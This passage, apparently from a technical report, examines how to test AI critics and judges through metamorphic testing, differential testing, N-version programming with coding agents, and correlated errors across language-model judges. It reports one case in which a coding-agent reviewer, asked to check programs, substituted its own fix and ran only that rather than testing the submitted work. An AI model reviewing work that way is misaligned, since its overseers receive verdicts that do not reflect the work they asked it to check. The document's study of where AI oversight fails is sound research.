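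Training on solutions that passed most of their tests generally produced better models than requiring solutions to pass every test, but the gain depended on good tests. With the simplest tests, relaxing the requirement lowered the score on one difficult benchmark by half a point. Correctness still mattered, since a model trained on solutions that passed their tests scored 3 points higher than one trained on failed solutions to the same problems.

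A team that has measured its tests' error rates can correct an average. If a share q of the work passes, the share that is really correct is

(q − (1 − s)) / (s − r).

With q = 0.68, s = 0.8 and r = 0, this gives 0.6. The formula gives the right average but doesn't show which passing solutions are wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar method, by Cai and colleagues, that corrects training rewards for the two kinds of error.

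### Settling a disagreement

When a critic rejects work that passed its tests, it should supply an input on which the work fails, and a program should run the submitted work on that input. Critics with tools don't reliably run the submitted work themselves. Farrag let a coding agent review 300 programs with permission to run code. The agent issued commands in 171 reviews and rejected the program in all of them. In 168 of those reviews, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that, which can't show that the original was broken.

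The next step is to compare the output with the written requirement. Comparing it with the reference solution isn't enough, because the reference may contain the same fault, as one of the stronger MBPP references did. If the requirement allows the input and determines the right output, the comparison shows whether the critic is right. If it is, the input should be added to the test suite so that later patches are tested on it too. If the requirement is ambiguous, as in 29 of Farrag's 135 cases, whoever is responsible for it has to decide what it means.

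When a critic accepts work that failed a test, someone should first check that the test ran properly, and then look for the requirement behind the failed assertion. In the Django example, the maintainer had asked for an error on anything except True or False, so the failure was justified. Nobody had asked Pylint's contributors for a function called `get_annotation`, so a failure over that name doesn't show whether the patch works. If a test has no requirement behind it, someone other than the agent whose patch failed should change it.

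Harder cases need several reviewers. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers review each flagged task. They judged the task from its description, tests and reference solution before reading the automated analysis, which made them less likely to defer to it. Tasks went to further review if the engineers disagreed or were unsure.

Teams should also check some of the work that both the critic and the tests accepted, because the two can miss the same fault. Farrag found one defective Java program that every reviewer had accepted under the longest prompt, but only by reusing an input that had exposed a fault elsewhere. Checking a random sample of accepted work would let a team estimate how many such faults remain.

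## Metamorphic testing of programs and of critics

Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs with one another rather than with an outside standard such as a reference answer, so the tester doesn't need to know the right output for any input. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed the method in a 1998 technical report (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*).

*How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the method with a program *P* that finds the shortest path between two points in a network whose links work in both directions.

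1. The tester states a metamorphic relation, a rule that connects the outputs for related inputs. Here, swapping the start and the goal must leave the length of the shortest path unchanged.
2. The tester picks a source input, such as network *G* with start *a* and goal *b*.
3. A transformation turns it into a follow-up input, the same network with start *b* and goal *a*.
4. The program runs on both inputs.
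5. The tester checks that |P(G, a, b)| = |P(G, b, a)|, where the bars mean the length of the path.

Suppose the shortest route from *a* to *b* goes through *c*, over links of length 3 and 5. A program that omits the last link returns 3 in one direction and 5 in the other. This mismatch reveals the fault without the tester having to work out the correct answer, 8. But a program that counts every link twice returns 16 both ways and passes. Passing therefore doesn't prove an answer right, which makes a metamorphic relation one of Howden's necessity oracles. A violation also doesn't show which of the two outputs is wrong.

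### How many relations it takes

Liu and colleagues measured how close such relations come to a full oracle. They took five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines and used a tool to make 4,733 copies, each with one small fault, such as a wrong arithmetic operator. After three hours of training, computer science students with no practical experience of testing worked alone for up to 90 minutes on each program, writing as many relations as they could. Together they produced 99 distinct valid relations and 11 invalid ones. The trainers usually spotted an invalid relation in less than a minute.

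The comparison used two baselines, each with 1,000 random inputs. One noticed a fault only when the program crashed, and the other was an oracle that compared every output with that of the correct program. If these detect *n*₀ and *n*₁ faulty copies, and the relations detect *n*, the relations' score is

(n − n₀) / (n₁ − n₀).

A score of 0 means the relations did no better than waiting for a crash, and a score of 1 means they matched the oracle.

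| Program's task | Valid relations | Score with all of them | Average number needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding nearest neighbours | 16 | 0.96 | 5 |
| Simplifying a finite automaton | 16 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Packing several knapsacks | 27 | 1.02 | 4 |
| Multiplying sparse matrices | 22 | 1.18 | 3 |
| Covering a set | 18 | 1.00 | 6 |

Some scores exceed 1 because the relations generated new inputs that the oracle baseline never tried.

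Nineteen of the 99 individual relations scored at least 0.9 alone, and 14 scored below 0.1. Liu and colleagues noticed that relations in the least effective sets tended to concern the same property of the program, so they asked four experienced assessors to group the relations by similarity. In 14 of the 20 combinations of assessor and program, choosing relations from different groups found significantly more faults, and more reliably, than choosing at random.

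The students' relations also exposed three real faults in the original programs. In the matrix program, one line read `ic[0] = 1` instead of `ic[1] = 1`, and 17 of the 22 relations detected the fault.

The conditions were favourable because the programs were small and had clear specifications, which let the students work out what had to stay the same. Relations are harder to find for a program whose purpose is vague.

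### The critic as the program under test

A critic can be tested in the same way. It takes a task and a piece of work as input and returns a verdict. Two kinds of metamorphic relation apply to it.

An invariance relation uses an edit that can't affect whether the work is correct, so the critic's verdict must stay the same. Examples include renaming the variables in a patch and rewording an argument without changing its claims.

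A sensitivity relation uses an edit that does affect correctness, so the verdict must change. Take a correct patch for the Django ticket, which checks the value's type, and replace that check with the faulty one that lets 1 and 0 through. A critic that accepted the first version must reject the second. A project's history can supply many such pairs, because undoing a bug fix puts the bug back. (The restored bug is a seeded fault, which can also help to estimate a critic's catch rate.)

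Testing a critic requires both invariance and sensitivity relations. A critic that accepts everything or rejects everything never changes its verdict, so it passes every invariance relation and fails only the sensitivity relations.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define a score for each family:

S = P(verdict stays the same | harmless edit)

R = P(verdict changes | edit that changes the correct verdict)

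The critic that accepts everything has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of the two scores is possible, so R can't be inferred from a high S. Averaging the scores doesn't help, since both of these useless critics would get 0.5. It is more useful to compare R with 1 − S, the rate at which harmless edits change the verdict. If the two are equal, the critic is no more likely to change its verdict when an edit introduces a real bug than when it only renames a variable.

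R counts a change of verdict in either direction. A critic that rejects the sound patch and accepts the broken one has changed its verdict, but both verdicts are wrong. When the tester knows which version is broken, the test should also require the critic to accept the sound patch and reject the broken one.

### What a disagreement proves

Invariance tests can put a lower limit on a critic's error rate even if nobody knows which pieces of work are correct. Suppose two versions of a piece of work are either both correct or both defective, and the critic must accept or reject each. If its verdicts differ, exactly one is wrong, but if they agree, either both are right or both are wrong.

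Let *d* be the share of pairs on which the verdicts differ, and *b* the share on which both are wrong. A pair of the first kind contains one error and a pair of the second kind contains two. Each pair has two verdicts, so the average error rate is

(d + 2b) / 2 = d/2 + b.

Since *b* can't be negative, the average error rate is at least *d*/2. If a critic disagrees with itself on 12% of pairs, at least 6% of its verdicts are wrong. It could also be wrong on all of the 88% where it agrees with itself, so its error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 94%, and the test sets no useful upper limit.

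The same argument works for sensitivity tests. If two versions have opposite labels and the critic gives them the same verdict, exactly one verdict is wrong. If this happens on a share *u* of pairs, the critic's average error rate across all pairs is at least *u*/2.

All of this assumes that the edit did what the tester intended. If only a share *t* of the disagreements come from pairs whose label stayed the same, the lower limit falls to *td*/2. With *d* = 12% and *t* = 0.62, the limit is 3.7%. It applies to one critic judging two versions of the work, whereas comparing different critics on the same work is a form of differential testing.

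### Tests of language models

In the largest experiment of this kind, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from earlier papers and implemented 36 of them. They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, using tasks such as answering questions about a passage and rating the sentiment of a sentence. The models violated the relation in 18% of the tests, ranging from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2.

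*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example with GPT-4o. The model was given a passage that said only that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque. It was asked what features glaciers had formed, and told to write "unknown" if the passage didn't say. It correctly wrote "unknown", but when the researchers added random spaces to the input, it answered "cirque".

Many of the violations were false alarms, though. Cho and colleagues inspected more than 900 by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was an edit that changed too much or too little. For example, a relation that introduces spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, and the result may no longer be the same question. In other cases, the program that compared the answers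 did not recognise that two answers both meant "unknown". Sometimes two different answers were both right, since Charles II, for example, was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

The relations also missed many errors. The datasets came with correct answers, which Cho and colleagues used only for comparison. In about 27% of the tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held, and in about 10% it was wrong and the relation failed. A single test therefore flagged only about a quarter of the wrong answers.

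*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced the false alarms by editing the logic of a question instead of its wording. Each question gave some premises and a conclusion, and the model had to say whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown. The method took each question in formal logic, applied a rule that preserves its meaning, and had a language model translate the result back into English. For example, "All birds can fly" could become "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave inconsistent answers in 21% to 29% of 3,091 tests.

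An audit of 360 violations found five false alarms, or 1.4%. GPT-5.4 screened the edited questions first and people checked only the 54 cases it flagged, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

Reordering, repeating or otherwise rearranging the premises changed the answer in 16% of tests, while consistently renaming the objects or properties changed it in 33%. In one case, a model correctly answered "true" to a question about a text summarisation program, but switched to "unknown" when abstract symbols replaced the meaningful terms. A code critic that relies on informative variable names could fail in the same way.

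Zhou and colleagues also had the correct answers, so their results show how far the *d*/2 bound can fall below the real error rate. The bound still holds with three possible answers, since two different answers can't both be right. GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 26.8% of pairs, which proves an average error rate of at least 13.4%. It gave the same wrong answer twice on another 16.4% of pairs, so its real error rate was at least 29.8%, more than double the 13.4% bound.

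Consistency can fall while accuracy improves. When Zhou and colleagues told DeepSeek Reasoner to reason step by step, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 61.8% to 72.4%, but its violations also rose, from 20.7% to 29.4%. The share of pairs with two matching wrong answers fell from 29.4% to 13.9%. Someone tracking only violations would have concluded that the instruction made the model worse.

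### Tests of judges

Chen and colleagues measured both S and R for seven models that judged whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The harmless edits changed the format, style or word order. The other edits made the claim too strong, for example by dropping the word "may" or by turning a result about one river basin into a result about all basins.

Three annotators labelled 478 edits without knowing what each was meant to do. Chen and colleagues kept only the edits whose majority label matched the intended one, and excluded two types of edit on which the annotators agreed too little. The table shows how often the remaining edits changed the judges' verdicts.

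| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the format | No | 2.9% |
| Changing the style | No | 5.3% |
| Reordering the sentence | No | 8.4% |
| Removing a hedge | Yes | 21.0% |
| Adding an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
| Widening the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Presenting one observation as a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
| Removing a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
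| Extending the claim to another field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Strengthening a quantifier | Yes | 44.5% |

On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. The judges clearly reacted to the meaning of the claims, since edits that changed the correct verdict changed their verdicts about six times as often as harmless edits did. However, in the pairs where the correct verdict had changed, they gave both versions the same verdict 68% of the time. By the argument above, at least 34% of their verdicts on these pairs were wrong, compared with 50% for a judge that accepted every claim.

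These scores depend partly on the cut-offs that Chen and colleagues used to convert the judges' numerical ratings into verdicts. They chose cut-offs that kept S at 0.90 or above. A different cut-off could have raised R, but more verdicts would have changed after harmless edits. The experiment also used only single sentences about science, so the figures may not apply to code.

All seven judges noticed increases in a claim's scope more often than increases in how certain it sounded. A single score for overclaiming would have hidden this difference.

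*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a tool meant to automate such tests for any judge, using a fixed set of edits. One edit rewrites a response so that it clearly breaks the marking criteria, which should reverse the verdict. Others only change the formatting or paraphrase the response, which should leave the verdict unchanged.

Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, object that the right relation depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. Formatting may not affect whether a summary is faithful to its source, but it does affect whether the summary looks professional. Adding a relevant detail should lower a score for concision and may raise a score for coverage. Their system therefore gives an AI agent the judge's instructions, code and sample inputs, and asks it to write tests for that particular judge.

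One of the resulting tests took a neutral report about a neighbourhood energy programme and added a remark comparing a residents' association to a daycare room. The remark contained no swear words, but adding it still shouldn't lower the toxicity score. The required relation is s₂ ≥ s₁ − ε, where s₁ and s₂ are the scores before and after the edit and ε allows for random variation. Such relations work for judges that give scores instead of verdicts.

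The agent proposed 133 groups of tests for judges of five qualities, including faithfulness and toxicity. Automated validation kept 77 groups, and 31 of these exposed at least one fault. The fixed set of edits produced 21 valid groups, of which 10 exposed a fault. Three GPT-5.2 verdicts determined which tests were valid, so some of the apparent faults may come from bad tests.

Ludwick and Hsiao also checked whether models that passed more tests were better judges. They ranked 11 models by how often they passed the faithfulness tests, and again by how well they separated summaries that people had labelled faithful from those labelled unfaithful. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.85 for the tailored tests but only 0.10 for the fixed set, on which judges of quite different quality had similarly high pass rates. This is encouraging evidence that a good set of relations can rank judges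 without labels, but it covers only faithfulness and 11 models, and a ranking doesn't give any judge's error rate.

A tester can also edit the critic's instructions or its evidence. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) cites Weng and colleagues, who reworded a safety judge's policy without changing its meaning. The paper's own method keeps an agent's actions and the criterion fixed and changes only how the record of those actions is presented. Liu and Gao similarly swapped true notes for false ones, but they also knew the correct verdicts.

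### Guessed and provable relations

A false metamorphic relation produces false alarms however carefully the tester applies it. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, note that testers usually guess their relations, extract them from data or collect them from volunteers. For optimisation models, the relations can be proved instead.

An optimisation model states a decision problem in mathematical form, with a quantity to maximise or minimise and limits on what is allowed. Language models now write these from plain descriptions, and a faulty one often runs normally and returns a plausible number. But mathematics dictates how a correct one must respond to changes:

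- Raising a capacity can't make the best result worse, because every plan that was allowed before is still allowed.
- If a problem involves only costs and all its requirements fall to zero, the minimum cost must be zero.
- If two products play identical roles, swapping all their figures must leave the best result unchanged.

Li and Hai applied a set of such tests to models built from 326 problems with known correct formulations. The tests flagged none of the correct models, while an earlier method flagged 54.9% of them. The earlier method cut a capacity almost to zero and reported a missing constraint if the result changed by less than 5%, a guessed threshold. But the result can also stay the same in a correct model, for instance when a tighter limit elsewhere already determines the best plan.

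The provable tests caught 56.1% of the main errors that Li and Hai planted. Li and Hai also proved that such tests cannot detect some errors. If a model multiplies one figure by the wrong factor, as in a unit error, it will pass every test that varies only that figure. Swapping two equivalent products can expose the mistake, but many problems have no such pair.

The proofs also assume that someone has correctly identified the role of each number, such as a capacity or a cost. In practice, a language model extracts these roles from the description, and a mistake in this step can make a correct optimisation model fail the test. Li and Hai examined 155 alarms about optimisation models whose final value was right, and traced only about a quarter of them to real defects.

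Relations for critics are rarely this certain to hold. A survey, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), warns that relations written by language models can sound plausible but be invalid, and suggests checking them against specifications and existing tests before use. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) screens each reworded input with a model that estimates whether one text implies another. It requires the original and reworded texts to imply each other, because an edit that only drops important context would pass a check in one direction. This reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them, because the screening model can also make mistakes.

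Metamorphic relations for code critics come closest to being provable. An editing tool can rename a local variable throughout a function, which leaves the behaviour of nearly all programs unchanged. A tester can also undo a bug fix, then run the test that exposed the original bug to confirm that the bug is back.

For prose, the tester has to rely on human judgement, and people may not agree. Chen and colleagues had planned to treat two kinds of added wording as harmless: padding and more precise description. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", asserted something the evidence didn't support. Even after they filtered out such phrases, one annotator usually thought describing something more precisely made the claim stronger, while the other two almost never did. The instructions given to the annotators hadn't settled the question, so Chen and colleagues dropped both kinds of edit.

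## Differential testing and the problem of shared errors

Unlike metamorphic testing, which runs one program on several related inputs, differential testing runs several programs on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. The equivalent for AI critics is asking a second critic, which helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

### A second program as the oracle

*Pseudo-oracles for Non-testable Programs* (1981), which Weyuker wrote with Martin Davis, had already suggested checking a non-testable program against a second one written independently from the same specification. The second program is only a stand-in for an oracle, since it may contain faults of its own.

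William McKeeman made this a routine testing method in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998). He tested C compilers, which translate C programs into processor instructions. Several C compilers already existed, so nobody had to write a second version. A computer generated random C programs and gave each one to all the compilers. If the results differed, or if a compiler crashed or never finished, the tester had a possible bug to examine.

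The best-known later tool of this kind is Csmith, which Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) described in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Each program Csmith generates ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

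C suits this method because one published standard defines what most programs must do, so compilers from rival companies should agree. But the standard leaves some behaviour open, such as what happens when a signed integer grows too large for its type, so two correct compilers can give different results. Csmith avoids generating programs that depend on such behaviour, because they would cause false alarms.

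When two outputs differ and only one can be right, at least one program is wrong, by the same reasoning as the *d*/2 bound for a single critic. A third program usually shows which one. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the programs may share an error. Yang and colleagues recognised this risk but never saw two unrelated compilers print the same wrong result for a Csmith program. They suspected that most bugs were in the stages that work on each compiler's internal version of the program, which differs greatly between compilers. The checksum probably helped too, since it has so many possible wrong values that two unrelated errors will rarely produce the same one.

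*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates the chance that two models are both wrong from the chance that, when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. The second chance is always 100% for critics that only accept or reject a patch, because there is only one wrong verdict. Two critics can reject the same patch for unrelated reasons, so asking each one for a failing input or a faulty line makes accidental agreement less likely.

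### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers also hoped to use separately written programs in live systems. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, all the versions run together, and the system acts on the majority's output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two or more fail on about three inputs in a million.

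John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Working separately, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment, then ran on one million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from a reference program's.

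The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 702 of the million inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if versions failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The expected count has a standard deviation of about 11, so the observed count is roughly 100 standard deviations too high. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

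One pair of programs shows how strong the dependence could be. A Virginia program failed on 323 inputs and an Irvine program on 936. If their failures were independent, we would expect about 0.3 shared failures (323 × 936 / 1,000,000). Instead, the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs where the Virginia program failed.

The students misunderstood the same difficult parts of the problem without copying from one another. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

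Voting still helped. The published failure counts imply that a majority vote among three versions, averaged over every possible trio, failed on about 37 inputs in a million. That is far fewer than 702, but if the versions had failed independently, it would have been about 1.

### The dispute over independence

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the classroom programmers had written a small program without a prescribed method or enough testing, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had produced few identical faults.

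In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs before the 200-test screen, and that the programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The UCLA specifications were longer partly because they prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Above all, the UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the reliability of a vote among programs depends on how often that happens.

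A later NASA study settled much of the argument about independence (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). It used 20 versions written at four universities, with a method close to the one the critics recommended, and it also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, was a co-author.

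Knight and Leveson objected to calculating the reliability of N-version programming as if failures were independent, though they did not conclude that the technique was useless. They objected especially to doing this for aircraft, where the target can be one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at such low failure rates.

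### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to AI coding agents, varying the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200-test screen. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

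Many of the failures came from the same geometric mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Several agents, writing in different programming languages, calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain the points if they form a long, flat triangle.

Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence for the method. But much of the gain came from outvoting a single bad program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. The worst trio failed 419 times, so voting protected well against an unusually bad program but helped much less against the shared mistake.

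*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more broadly, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from a mixture of models achieved 44% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, compared with 24% for five programs from the same model. Asking for a different style of solution made almost no difference, and failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest number allowed.

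No combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.98 alone and 0.97 when paired with GPT-4.1 mini, the strongest pairing. These scores cover only programs that had passed three basic tests.

### How much a second critic adds

The same problem affects critics. Suppose two critics each miss a share *m* of defective work, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the critics always miss the same work. The share that both miss is

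m² + ρm(1 − m).

If each critic misses 20% of errors, the probability that both miss a given error is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The table also shows the share of the first critic's misses that the second catches.

| Correlation ρ | Defects both critics miss | First critic's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
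| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

At ρ = 0.5, the second critic still catches 80% of all defects but only 40% of those the first critic missed. Its overall catch rate is therefore a poor measure of how many additional defects it finds.

The relevant correlation is the one between critics' errors on defective work. Correlations from multiple-choice exams or forecasting show that models share errors, but they can't be used directly in this formula to predict how two critics will do on patches.

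### How similar language models' errors are

Two accurate models will often both be right, so a measure of shared errors has to allow for that. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If two models with that accuracy are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway from 82% to 100%. When both models have the same error rate, this measure equals ρ.

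Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined the measure by using the models' answer probabilities and counting different wrong answers as disagreement. They applied it to 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

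Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge answers by 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. A critic from another company can therefore still favour a model that makes the same mistakes. These results are correlations, so they don't show that similarity caused the higher scores.

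Later results don't all show that models' errors become steadily more similar as the models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways, while weaker models' failures overlapped most. The tasks may partly explain the difference, since a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers and a program can fail in many ways. The weaker models may also have shared simple mistakes that the stronger ones avoided.

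Newer models can still make very similar errors. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini 3 models estimated how strongly each of several variables affects an outcome. Their errors correlated at 0.96 to 0.99, though across only 34 estimates. On the real datasets, the correlations fell after the researchers removed one component the errors shared, the difference between a variable's overall association with the outcome and its effect with the other variables held constant.

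*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable for both people and models, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Although models share many errors, disagreement between them can still show where to look. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. They then measured how surprising the second model found the answer's wording:

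CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

Here *T* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, and pₜ is the probability that the second model gave to token *t*. The score is 2 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.5, and 100 if it gave every token 0.01. In one example, Llama 3 8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen 2.5 7B gave that year a low probability.

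Gorbett and Jana compared this score with other warning signs on four tasks: exam questions (MMLU), trivia questions with and without a relevant passage (TriviaQA), and school maths (GSM8K). The table gives the average AUC, which is the probability that a wrong answer is rated more suspicious than a right one. It covers model pairs in which the second model was more accurate by over 5 percentage points.

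| Warning sign | MMLU | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model finds the wording surprising | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model is unsure what comes next | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Second model's own answer differs | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Ten answers from the first model vary | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Second model says the answer is wrong | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

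Having the second model answer the question itself worked best on three of the four tasks. On GSM8K, the second model was often far better at maths than the first. Qwen 7B solved 90% of the problems, so an answer that differed from its own was usually wrong. Asking the second model whether the answer was right was barely better than guessing on the first three tasks. The main advantage of the surprise score is that reading it takes much less computation than generating a new answer.

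On MMLU, a same-sized second model from another family could do as well as a much stronger one. The accuracy gap between the two models had no clear relationship with how well the surprise score worked. One of the best results, an AUC of 0.90, came from Qwen 7B reading answers by OLMo 7B, though Qwen was also the more accurate of the two, answering 72% of the questions correctly to OLMo's 56%. On TriviaQA, a stronger second model helped. The AUC averaged 0.78 when the accuracy gap was large and 0.59 when it was small. When Qwen 7B read answers by Mistral 7B, with a gap of one point, the AUC was only 0.42, worse than guessing. GSM8K showed no clear trend.

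All of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the second model was never less accurate than the first. The results therefore don't show that a weaker critic can use disagreement to supervise a stronger model.

### Asking the same model again

Repeated sampling needs no second model, but in the comparison by Gorbett and Jana, drawing ten answers took at least ten times as much computation as having a second model read one answer. Repeated sampling exposes errors that vary from run to run, such as guesses at a fact the model doesn't know. That may be why it did slightly better than a second model on trivia questions without a passage. But it can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. On MMLU, where confident mistakes were common, it did much worse than comparing answers with a second model.

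Im's critic of customer-service agents almost never changed its verdict when asked again, although it often disagreed with the benchmark's scoring.

### Panels of judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several different models, usually by majority vote. Unlike models in a debate, the judges don't respond to one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on four datasets. On three, the judges decided how two statements were related or which explanation fitted a pair of observations, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. On the fourth, RewardBench, they chose the better of two responses.

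Kohli summarised the overlap as an effective number of independent votes. With *k* judges and an average error correlation of ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

On the first dataset, MNLI, ρ was 0.39, so nine judges gave about as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

| Dataset | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
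|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, even the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem either, since the three most similar pairs each consisted of models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

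Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But RewardBench has firmer answers, and the correlation there was also high, at 0.44. A panel also offers some protection against choosing a bad judge when a team has no labelled examples to show which judge is best. Kohli cites earlier work by Verga and colleagues in which panels of small models did better than a single large judge.

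For subjective work, a disagreement may not reveal an error. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to changes. On 45% to 50% of the commit messages, six people's ratings differed by at least 2 points on a 0-to-4 scale. Neither two judging methods that use several AI agents nor three newer models, including GPT-5.5, consistently improved on the older single judges.

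### When another critic helps

Adding another critic helps if it catches enough of the defects the existing one misses to justify its false alarms. Suppose two critics each catch 80% of defective work and wrongly reject 10% of good work, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both for missed defects and for false rejections. The table shows the results for 1,000 pieces of work, 100 of them defective.

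| Rule | Defective pieces caught | Good pieces rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Use one critic | 80 | 90 |
| Reject if either critic rejects | 88 | about 130 |
| Reject only if both reject | 72 | about 50 |

Rejecting a piece when either critic flags it catches 8 more defects but also rejects about 40 more good pieces. This rule is worth using if missing one defect is worse than wrongly rejecting about five good pieces. If the critics' errors were independent, the same rule would catch 96 defects but reject 171 good pieces, because the critics would share fewer misses and fewer false alarms. A person could instead examine only the pieces on which the critics disagree, but that would leave the 12 defects that both accepted.

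Adding weak critics to a majority vote can lower its accuracy even when errors are independent. If one critic is right 90% of the time and two others 70%, the majority is right only 87% of the time. Kohli found something similar on MNLI with a panel of nine judges. For six of them, removing that judge alone raised the panel's accuracy.

The most direct way to assess a new critic is to give it defective work that the current critic has accepted. Seeded faults can supply such cases, but the sample has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. If the current critic misses 20 seeded faults and the new one catches 8 of them, the new critic's estimated catch rate on faults the current one misses is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 61%.

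A different kind of evidence may help more than having another model read the same text. In Jain and colleagues' experiment on choosing patches, combining a model's reading of the patches with test results solved more issues than either method alone. The tests were imperfect, but running the code could expose faults that the model missed when reading.

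## Building a check where none is supplied

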